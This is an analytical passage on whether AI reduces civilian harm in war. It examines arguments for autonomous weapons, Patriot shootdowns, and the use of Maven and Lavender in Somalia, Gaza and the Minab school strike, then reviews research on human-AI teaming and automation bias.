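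Heller relies more on experiments. In one, police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. Anxiety almost doubled their mistakes, to nearly 20%. In another, Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep, and their thinking deteriorated more than if they had been drunk.

People also make such mistakes when they are in no danger themselves. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military mistook their car for one that Islamic State planned to blow up. An Air Force general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023) notes that the general also blamed a lack of high-resolution video.

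### What gets civilians killed

Anger and cruelty explain only some civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, of the military research organization CNA, reported in 2018 that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) used about 2,000 incidents from several wars to study how such harm happens. In most of the cases they reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians.

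| Cause | Example | What software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | Troops take girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men | Recognize objects more accurately |
| Losing the right target | Surveillance switches from a fighter's car to a civilian's | Warn that the car has changed |
| Missing civilians who are already there | A family is hiding in a building | Spot clues in newer images, such as an extra car outside |
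| Missing civilians who arrive late | Someone walks into the area just before impact | Watch the surroundings while the operator zooms in |
| Unexpected effects of the weapon | The strike sets off explosives stored at the target | Very little, if nobody knows they are there |

Software could also look for the red cross or red crescent on a hospital that a pilot has failed to recognize. Lewis and Ilachinski think some of these warnings might have prevented a strike like the one in Kabul.

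But these proposals are mostly for decision support. Armies already use such support to find targets, through systems such as the American Maven and the Israeli Lavender, but Lewis and Ilachinski found no military that chooses equipment for how well it protects civilians. If image recognition becomes excellent, the fair comparison for an autonomous weapon will be a soldier with the same software.

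Civilian harm also results from how armies plan and give orders. An officer can move a checkpoint away from a bend so that drivers have time to stop, or use snipers where an air strike would endanger a whole building. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski considered such choices too open-ended for AI, though recent progress may have made that judgment out of date. Margulies describes how American units relied too heavily on claims of self-defense and so avoided stricter checks on their strikes. Better software would do less to fix this problem, because an autonomous weapon under the same commanders could operate under the same loose rules.

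Armies can also reduce civilian harm while soldiers still decide when to fire. In the first half of 2005, US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in confrontations at checkpoints and around convoys, and the number fell sharply after they changed their procedures. In Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year of similar reforms, with no apparent harm to the missions. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed. Still, they weaken Heller's case that human error in war is nearly impossible to correct. Heller shows that training rarely removes people's biases, but a good procedure can limit the damage a biased person does.

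### From human error to machine error

Evidence about soldiers' mistakes cannot show how many mistakes a machine would make. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 10 of every 1,000 encounters, six times because of fear, anger or fatigue and four times because their information is misleading. A machine could avoid the first six mistakes and still make the other four. It would then do better than the soldiers only if its own faults caused fewer than six new mistaken attacks.

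Those faults could include bias. Margulies warns that software can pick up racial and other biases from the data developers give it, even though it does not get angry.

Heller cites two systems as evidence about machines. A Chinese company's system sorted photographs of consumer products with 94.78% accuracy, and a security product recognized some types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Both results come from far easier conditions than a battlefield. Even 95% accuracy could be disastrous where few people are armed. If 20 people in a crowd of 2,000 have rifles, and the system is right 95% of the time about both armed and unarmed people, it will correctly flag 19 people and wrongly flag 99. Heller criticizes soldiers for ignoring base rates such as this 1%, but the same problem affects the software.

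More frequent wars could also cancel any benefit to civilians. Heller accepts that sending machines in place of soldiers would make it easier for democracies to go to war, and calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. Even if these weapons halved civilian deaths per war, total civilian deaths would rise if states fought more than twice as many similar wars.

### Automated air defense

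Armies have used automated weapons against incoming missiles for decades because people often react too slowly. The American Patriot system tracks objects by radar and classifies them. Depending on its setting, it either recommends firing or fires unless someone stops it, which makes it supervised automation.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly planes and killed three people. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery received no identification signal from the plane, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British military inquiry found that the army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed. On 2 April, another battery readied its launchers in response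 to a false missile track. The system was set to fire automatically, and it shot down a US Navy Hornet.

How bad this record looks depends on whether the shootdowns are measured against flights or against targets. The US Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 allied flights in the war, so two shootdowns is a very low rate per flight. But Patriots fired on only about nine Iraqi missiles, so roughly two of their 11 targets were friendly. (The Met's facial recognition error rate is likewise far lower per face than per alert.) The automation was dangerous around friendly aircraft, but a crew without it would not be a sensible baseline for missile defense, because people cannot intercept a ballistic missile by hand.

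Arkin and Heller both use an earlier case, from 1988, in which the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. By contrast, the crew that shot down the Tornado trusted software that had wrongly classified it as a threat, so removing them would not have saved the plane.

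Patriot operators are an unreliable check in another way. In a 1995 experiment that Heller describes, operators made different decisions about the same aircraft when they received the same information in a different order. Software could avoid that error but still misclassify a plane as a missile, as happened in 2003.

### Judging context

Critics object that telling a civilian from a fighter requires understanding people. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine might classify the children as armed attackers and the mother as a third person charging, when a human might understand what is happening.

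Heller replies that the law usually depends on what people visibly do, whatever their intentions. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target unless he raises his hands to surrender. Recognizing a uniform or raised hands is more like identifying an object than inferring intentions. Heller concedes that if the toy guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing helpful, a human would be better able to understand the scene.

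This reply works best in wars between uniformed armies, but much of the evidence about human error comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where insurgents dressed like civilians. Better object recognition might have saved the girls with sickles. Lewis also mentions a farmer whom a sniper saw in a ditch after a firefight, and a convoy of women and children that a helicopter crew took for an attack force. Better object recognition might not have saved them, because the sniper and the crew misjudged what these people were doing and why.

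Proportionality is harder still, because someone has to weigh likely civilian deaths against the value of destroying a target. Heller agrees that machines will struggle with this in some settings but sees no reason to think soldiers do better. There may be no such reason, but the claim that machines do as well as soldiers would still need its own evidence.

A machine's lack of fear could be an advantage in ambiguous cases. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved to get a better view and saw that they were children. A robot could wait like this more often because it would have no crew to put at risk. The benefit shrinks when the weapon protects other people, as a Patriot missile system does, because they may be killed if it waits.

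### Who answers for a mistake

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody intended or foresaw, there may be no one to punish. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that using such a weapon is unethical unless someone can be held responsible for what it does.

Heller answers that the same gap already exists for soldiers. A soldier who destroys an ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank, has not committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. A court could still convict someone who knew of a fault, such as a programmer who knew that a weapon confused police with soldiers and said nothing, even if the officer who launched it was innocent.

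This is a good reply about criminal law, but armies also hold people to account in other ways. A commander can discipline a careless soldier or take away his weapon, even if he has committed no crime. An army can withdraw faulty software too, but only if it investigates and finds the fault. Heller says what matters is whether machines would make more of these unpunishable mistakes than soldiers do. The objection from responsibility then depends partly on the error rate, which nobody knows.

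### Dignity and mercy

Some critics think it is wrong for a machine to kill a person even if fewer people die as a result. They argue that such a killing treats the victim as a data point, without anyone recognizing that a human life is at stake. Heller replies that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't recognize its victims as individuals either, and that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may fully understand what it will do.

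The objection applies to bombing as well as to autonomous weapons, but that doesn't make it mistaken, since someone could consistently condemn both. Heller admits that no argument can refute people who object regardless of the consequences, though even Sparrow concedes that saving civilian lives would be a strong reason to use the weapons.

A more practical problem is the loss of mercy, since a soldier may refuse to fire on civilians. Heller suggests programming weapons never to attack anyone they identify as a civilian, and points out that soldiers often carry out massacres. But a government that orders massacres would have no reason to install such a rule, and without it the weapons would fire as ordered.

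Soldiers also sometimes spare enemies they could lawfully kill. Heller dismisses this as rare, writing that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law allows it. But the Vietnam figure behind that claim measures how many soldiers fired at the enemy, not how many were willing to kill whenever they lawfully could. Arkin cites an estimate that only 15% of American soldiers fired in the Second World War, though historians have since questioned how its author arrived at it. A weapon that always fired when the law allowed it could kill more enemy soldiers even while sparing civilians.

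### Idealized humans and idealized machines

Heller accuses critics of comparing machines with a soldier who sees clearly, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. To show how unrealistic this is, he changes the story of the children with toy guns. The soldier is now a terrified recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend die.

Heller doesn't consider how the machine would perform under worse conditions, such as with a dusty camera, training images from another country, or an enemy that has learned how to fool it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey made a similar complaint in 2012, calling the technology "hopeware" and urging armies to spend the money on training and monitoring soldiers instead.

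Arkin is more cautious about the machine, and wrote in 2010 that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) says that robots could outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until they meet international standards. His prototype had run only in simulation. He expects the benefits to come in narrow situations in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency, although the survey he uses to show how badly soldiers behave comes from a counterinsurgency.

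In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) repeats his earlier suggestion that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct. Independent monitoring could be valuable, because only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines in the Iraq survey said they would report a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent civilian. But an unarmed camera could do the monitoring, so this benefit doesn't require a weapon.

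Heller would have people check an autonomous weapon and choose its targets before the fighting, when they can think calmly, and then leave it to operate. This would avoid many errors made under pressure. But Lewis and Ilachinski found that people moving into the target area unnoticed were a leading cause of civilian harm in recent American operations. An officer who approved the weapon in the morning cannot know that a family has since walked into the street. The weapon would have to detect them by itself, and neither Arkin nor Heller cites a field test in which an autonomous weapon did so more reliably than a soldier.

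## AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

The case for autonomous weapons depends mostly on what future machines might do, but the American military has used AI to help choose targets since 2017. In Somalia, Gaza and Iran, AI supported the decisions, but people still approved the strikes. The obvious baseline is the same army planning its strikes without the software. No army has published a comparison of civilian harm with and without it, so the evidence comes from outside monitors, leaks and investigations of one disastrous strike.

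### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to automate the watching of drone video. Contractors trained algorithms on vast numbers of images and videos to pick out objects such as vehicles and people. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes the wider aim as combining drone, radar, satellite and text data to detect threats and track targets, so that the military could strike faster. Google worked on the project at first but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir stepped in.

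Palantir's Maven Smart System brings the data together on one screen, where staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it cuts hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them, taking account of fuel and munitions. By early 2026 it also used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarize documents. A commander still decides whether to strike, so the autonomous weapons treaty that states were discussing in November 2026 would not cover Maven. The UN's definition requires a single system to both select and attack a target.

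A correct detection can still lead to civilian deaths, as may have happened during a 2019 raid in Syria. American special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was focused there. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

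If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly performed its narrow task of detecting a vehicle. It could not identify who was inside. Without the software, the three men might have driven past unnoticed.

Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is old. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, in which the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but newer public tests of Maven against analysts are hard to find. Even a current accuracy figure would be weak evidence about civilian harm, because it would combine misses with false alarms,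 and civilians are killed mainly as a result of false alarms.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by American special forces. Its developers had first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version of the investigation published in The Intercept, Shabibi examines what happened to civilians afterwards. The figures, as Bot Mutiny reports them, come from Airwars, a monitoring group that tracks alleged American strikes.

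| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths rose by 54, partly because there were more strikes and partly because the average strike killed more civilians. Writing *N* for the number of strikes and *r* for deaths per strike, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one, the increase splits like this:

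$$\underbrace{(N_1 - N_0)\,r_0}_{89 \times 0.391 \,\approx\, 35} + \underbrace{N_1\,(r_1 - r_0)}_{153 \times 0.126 \,\approx\, 19} = 54$$

If the death rate per strike had not changed, the 89 extra strikes would have killed about 35 more civilians. The other 19 deaths come from the higher death rate per strike, but about 11 of them also depend on the extra strikes, because the higher rate would have added only eight deaths over 64 strikes. Roughly two thirds of the increase, at least, therefore came with the rise in the number of strikes.

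The higher death rate could be due to chance. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the ratio between those shares runs from about 0.7 to 2.9, which includes the possibility of no increase. Chance does not plausibly explain why the number of strikes more than doubled.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also began using private contractors more. The Intercept (2019) reported that attacks had at least tripled under Trump.

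Looser rules could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, so the Airwars totals don't show whether the AI increased or reduced civilian deaths. If the new rules alone would have raised deaths to 0.60 per strike, the same 153 strikes would have killed about 92 civilians, and Maven would have prevented 13 deaths. If the rules alone would have raised deaths only to 0.45 per strike, the total would have been about 69, and Maven would have caused 10 more.

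Maven may also have contributed to the increase in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks. If so, some of the 35 deaths should be counted among its effects, even if it made each strike safer.

A better baseline would be the months in 2017 after the rules were loosened but before Maven arrived. The published "before" period also includes earlier time under the stricter rules. But those months probably contain few strikes, and researchers still wouldn't know which later strikes used the software, because the Pentagon rarely discloses it. Shabibi concludes that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases.

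The official record doesn't establish whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm, either. The Intercept (2020) reported early that year that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in an April 2018 airstrike. The command's internal documents listed allegations that attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. These allegations are not confirmed casualties, but a military that confirms almost no allegations can't know whether its new software is helping.

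Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi is right that the Somali figures contain no evidence for this claim. The figures also don't show that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous, although the Intercept headline might lead a reader to think so.

### Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, the dispute is about software that identifies people. +972 Magazine and Local Call, two news outlets based in Israel, reported in April 2024 on Lavender, a system that scores residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Their account came from six Israeli intelligence officers.

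According to those officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 10% were wrongly marked, including people with only a loose connection to an armed group or none. The army then allowed officers to rely on the list. They often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Commanders permitted strikes that they expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior militants.

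The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because they have no access to the list or the records of these checks.

If the officers are right, the human check involved almost no scrutiny. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants, and confirming that a target was male would have caught few of them.

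The error rate alone doesn't explain most of the danger to civilians. In a hypothetical campaign of 100 strikes, each strike kills the intended person and three bystanders, and 10 of the intended people are civilians. The strikes kill 310 civilians. With perfect identification, the army would have called off the 10 mistaken strikes and spared 40 people, but the other 270 would still have died in strikes on real militants. Halving the number of bystanders killed in each strike would have spared 150. The limit on permitted civilian deaths, which people set, can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the software.

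Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts doing the same job without Lavender. The officers said that the army had previously reserved this kind of targeting for senior militants, and that staff had to gather evidence of the person's role and confirm where he was. That process was slow and covered far fewer people. A list of 37,000 names with a 20-second check almost certainly put more civilians at risk than the earlier process did.

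But after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army might not have kept its old process. It had decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, however junior. Without Lavender, it might have drawn up a long list by hand, with hurried checks and an error rate above 10%, or bombed areas where it believed militants lived. The bombing was already intense before the army reportedly approved reliance on Lavender's list, though the army had other AI tools by then, including the Gospel, which suggests buildings to strike. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) treats it as an open question whether a state in such a bitter urban war would destroy much less without these systems or would attack as widely as its staff could manage.

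### Whether people defer to the software

Critics of these systems often assume that officers will approve whatever the computer recommends. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, tested this in an experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants received information about a possible strike from either human intelligence officers or a decision-support system, then decided whether to approve the strike.

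Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from people than from AI. The gap was clearest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. If anything, participants showed algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The Kenyan clinicians who disregarded good advice from AI Consult may have been similarly reluctant.

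This result is a useful correction to an assumption that many writers repeat without testing, but, as Shereshevsky stresses, it comes from a single study with clear limitations. The study measured how willing people were to approve strikes, not how well they spot a mistaken target. Participants who reject the computer's good and bad recommendations equally often will protect some civilians by approving fewer strikes, but the strikes they do approve won't be more accurate.

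The experiment is also consistent with the account of Lavender. An officer who has 20 seconds for each name will approve most of them even if he distrusts the software, because he has no time to find a reason to refuse. The absence of automation bias therefore offers little protection if commanders set a pace that makes checking impossible. The finding about detail is also ambiguous, since fuller information may help an officer judge a target or may simply make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

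### A longer list of lawful targets

Bombing can increase even if every recommendation is correct and every strike is legal. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany argue that faster target production threatens a kind of restraint that the laws of war implicitly rely on. Those laws permit armies to attack enemy fighters and military objects but don't require them to attack every one. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and strike so many targets, a limit that AI weakens.

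In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. An army that attacked all of the AI system's targets would cause more total harm to civilians unless it cut the harm per strike by more than 99%, which no plausible gain in accuracy would achieve.

The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, and it assumes that armies will use the longer list to strike more often. They could instead attack only the targets with few civilians nearby. The war with Iran suggests that they may not. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 in the first month. By July, the American commander reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets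 was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

As a remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany propose tightening the rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on AI. The law could presume that such a strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high-value. A fixed limit could also tempt the defending side to put its fighters among civilians, which would undo some of the protection.

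### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media have reported 168 deaths.

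The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the United States had once classified the school building as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation into what went wrong. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The imagery was seven years old by the time of the strike.

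The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Military doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted this one.

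A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact" (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, The Korea Times, 2026). The mission thus rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the compound next door had strayed. Amnesty International likewise found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound. More accurate missiles would not have spared the school, because the planners had chosen it as a target.

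The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's judgment that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. This means the planners targeted the building without properly checking what it was, not that they knew it was full of children. The mission also cites civil society groups that considered outdated intelligence and poor verification the most likely explanation. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information.

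### Human error or too much trust in Maven

About two weeks after critics began blaming AI for the strike, Albergotti reported that humans were at fault, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The compound had probably been on a target list that analysts had built over decades. AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, while this one was known and fixed. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have noticed the changes only by comparing old images with current ones. Even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

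By November, a different explanation was also circulating. O'Connor writes that multiple media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI". The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts establishes whether Maven suggested the school as a target or planners took it from the old list.

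The two explanations are compatible. People left the wrong entry in the database, and software that draws on it will pass the error along, perhaps in a tidy, ranked list that makes an old entry look current. Speed makes the error harder to catch. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had reviewed many targets in advance, but Feldstein warns that the time for checking each one has become extremely short.

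Whether AI raised the harm at Minab depends on the alternative. If the military had fought the same war from the same database without Maven, it might well have hit the school anyway, since a Revolutionary Guard compound would have been an obvious early target, though a slower campaign would have left more time to look at each building. If a careful analyst with current photographs and an internet connection had checked the target instead, the school would probably have survived.

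Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake concerns another arrangement, in which someone tells the software to look for civilians. Computer vision could have compared the old and new images, and a program could have checked every target against public maps. Some targeting experts now want such automatic checks, according to The Decoder. These checks are a good idea and would cost little compared with a missile. But the military went to war with an advanced AI system and the school was still hit, so a check that the AI could have made but didn't should not count in its favor.

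Human targeting expertise had also declined before the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had faded as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. If an army lets its targeting expertise decline, it can more easily show that software outperforms its staff, but that result reflects the neglect as much as the quality of the software.

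The Minab strike alone is not enough to estimate a harm rate. An estimate would require a count of the civilians killed or injured across all 13,000 targets, and a similar count for a campaign without AI for comparison. The public knows about Minab because so many children died there. If an outdated entry led to a strike on an empty warehouse, probably no one would investigate, so the database could contain many more wrong targets than there are known tragedies.

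### An unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not released its findings as of 26 November 2026, O'Connor reports. The inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In May, the head of Central Command acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

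The delay matters for prevention as well as accountability. The inquiry could establish whether Maven recommended the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike saw on the screen and how long they looked at it. Those facts would make it possible to judge whether slower reviews, a better database or different software would have done most to prevent the strike.

Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in earlier American wars, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

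Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. It is unknown whether those staff would have caught the Minab entry. But with fewer people to investigate reports of civilian deaths, the official count could fall while the real number rises, which would make AI-assisted targeting look safer than it is.

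## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases differ in how much the AI decides, and even more in how well anyone has measured the result.

| Case | Degree of delegation | Human baseline | Outcome | Study design | Who supplied the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Full delegation | Average local drivers | Injury crashes per mile | Matched observation | Waymo (mileage and crash reports), police | About 80% fewer |
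| Tesla's FSD | Supervised automation | Teslas driven by hand | Major collisions per mile | Observation, matched only by road type | Tesla | About half as many, cause unclear |
| Breast screening | Decision support, but AI sets the number of readers | Two radiologists | Cancers found and missed | Randomized trial | Researchers and a screening programme | More found, no clear change in interval cancers |
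| Medical advice from language models | Mostly decision support | Clinicians or patients without AI | Errors, treatment failure | Randomized trials, written cases | Clinics, researchers, AI companies | Fewer errors by clinicians, health benefit unproven |
| Pretrial risk scores | Decision support | Judges without the score | New arrests, missed court dates, needless bail | Randomized trials, simulation | Courts and police | No clear gain in trials |
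| Policing | Decision support | Analysts, officers, witnesses | Crime, false alerts, wrongful arrests | Randomized trial for patrols, raw counts for faces | Police, researchers with a stake | No clear fall in crime, face searches unmeasured |
| Autonomous weapons | Full delegation | Soldiers under stress | Civilian deaths | Argument only | Armies, and only about soldiers | Unknown |
| AI-assisted targeting | Decision support | The same army without the software | Civilian deaths | Before-and-after comparison, leaks | Outside monitors, insiders | Unknown |

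### People and AI together

In six of the eight cases a person works alongside the AI, and it is tempting to assume that the two together must do at least as well as either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores:

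$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with both} - \text{average alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored above about 74% of people working alone. But the combinations did worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The loss came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a judge or a radiologist does. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, though the interval includes zero. Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. Combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone where people were better, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone where the AI was better.

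In the same set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

Most of those experiments predate modern language models, so the same researchers built a review that AI agents keep up to date (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Across 420 papers on generative AI, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (0.53) and again fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The shortfall is less certain than the gain because few experiments test the AI by itself, so the estimate rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results.

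Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory, but it fits the Swedish screening trial, in which software sorted the scans and radiologists read them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 skin specialists answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answer and sources from an AI system named CORA. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians did worse than CORA because they ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, and right in only 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong.

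People and an AI together beat the AI alone only if the people correct more of its wrong answers than they change right answers to wrong ones. That gets harder as the AI improves, because it leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) also found what they call a "dominance trap" in clinical data, in which a large lead for the AI can make people correct it less.

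The trap isn't inevitable. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several clinicians and several models beat clinicians or models alone on more than 2,100 written cases, because the clinicians and the models made different mistakes. But pooling many independent opinions is very different from asking one busy clinician to approve one recommendation.

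### Automation bias and distrust of algorithms

People can make decisions worse when working with AI by following its bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting its good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of automation bias in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Few hospitals would keep software that was wrong 30% of the time, so these results are closer to a worst case than to what hospitals should expect.

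Studies of more accurate software report much smaller effects, partly because they count all cases, including those where the AI was right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in only 0.2% of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those, and pathologists followed it in 12, or 10%. The 10% is the relevant figure for deciding whether a human check is worth having.

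Whether advice looks well supported also matters. When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases if the sources didn't seem to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and it suggests that the common remedy of having AI cite its sources can make wrong advice more persuasive.

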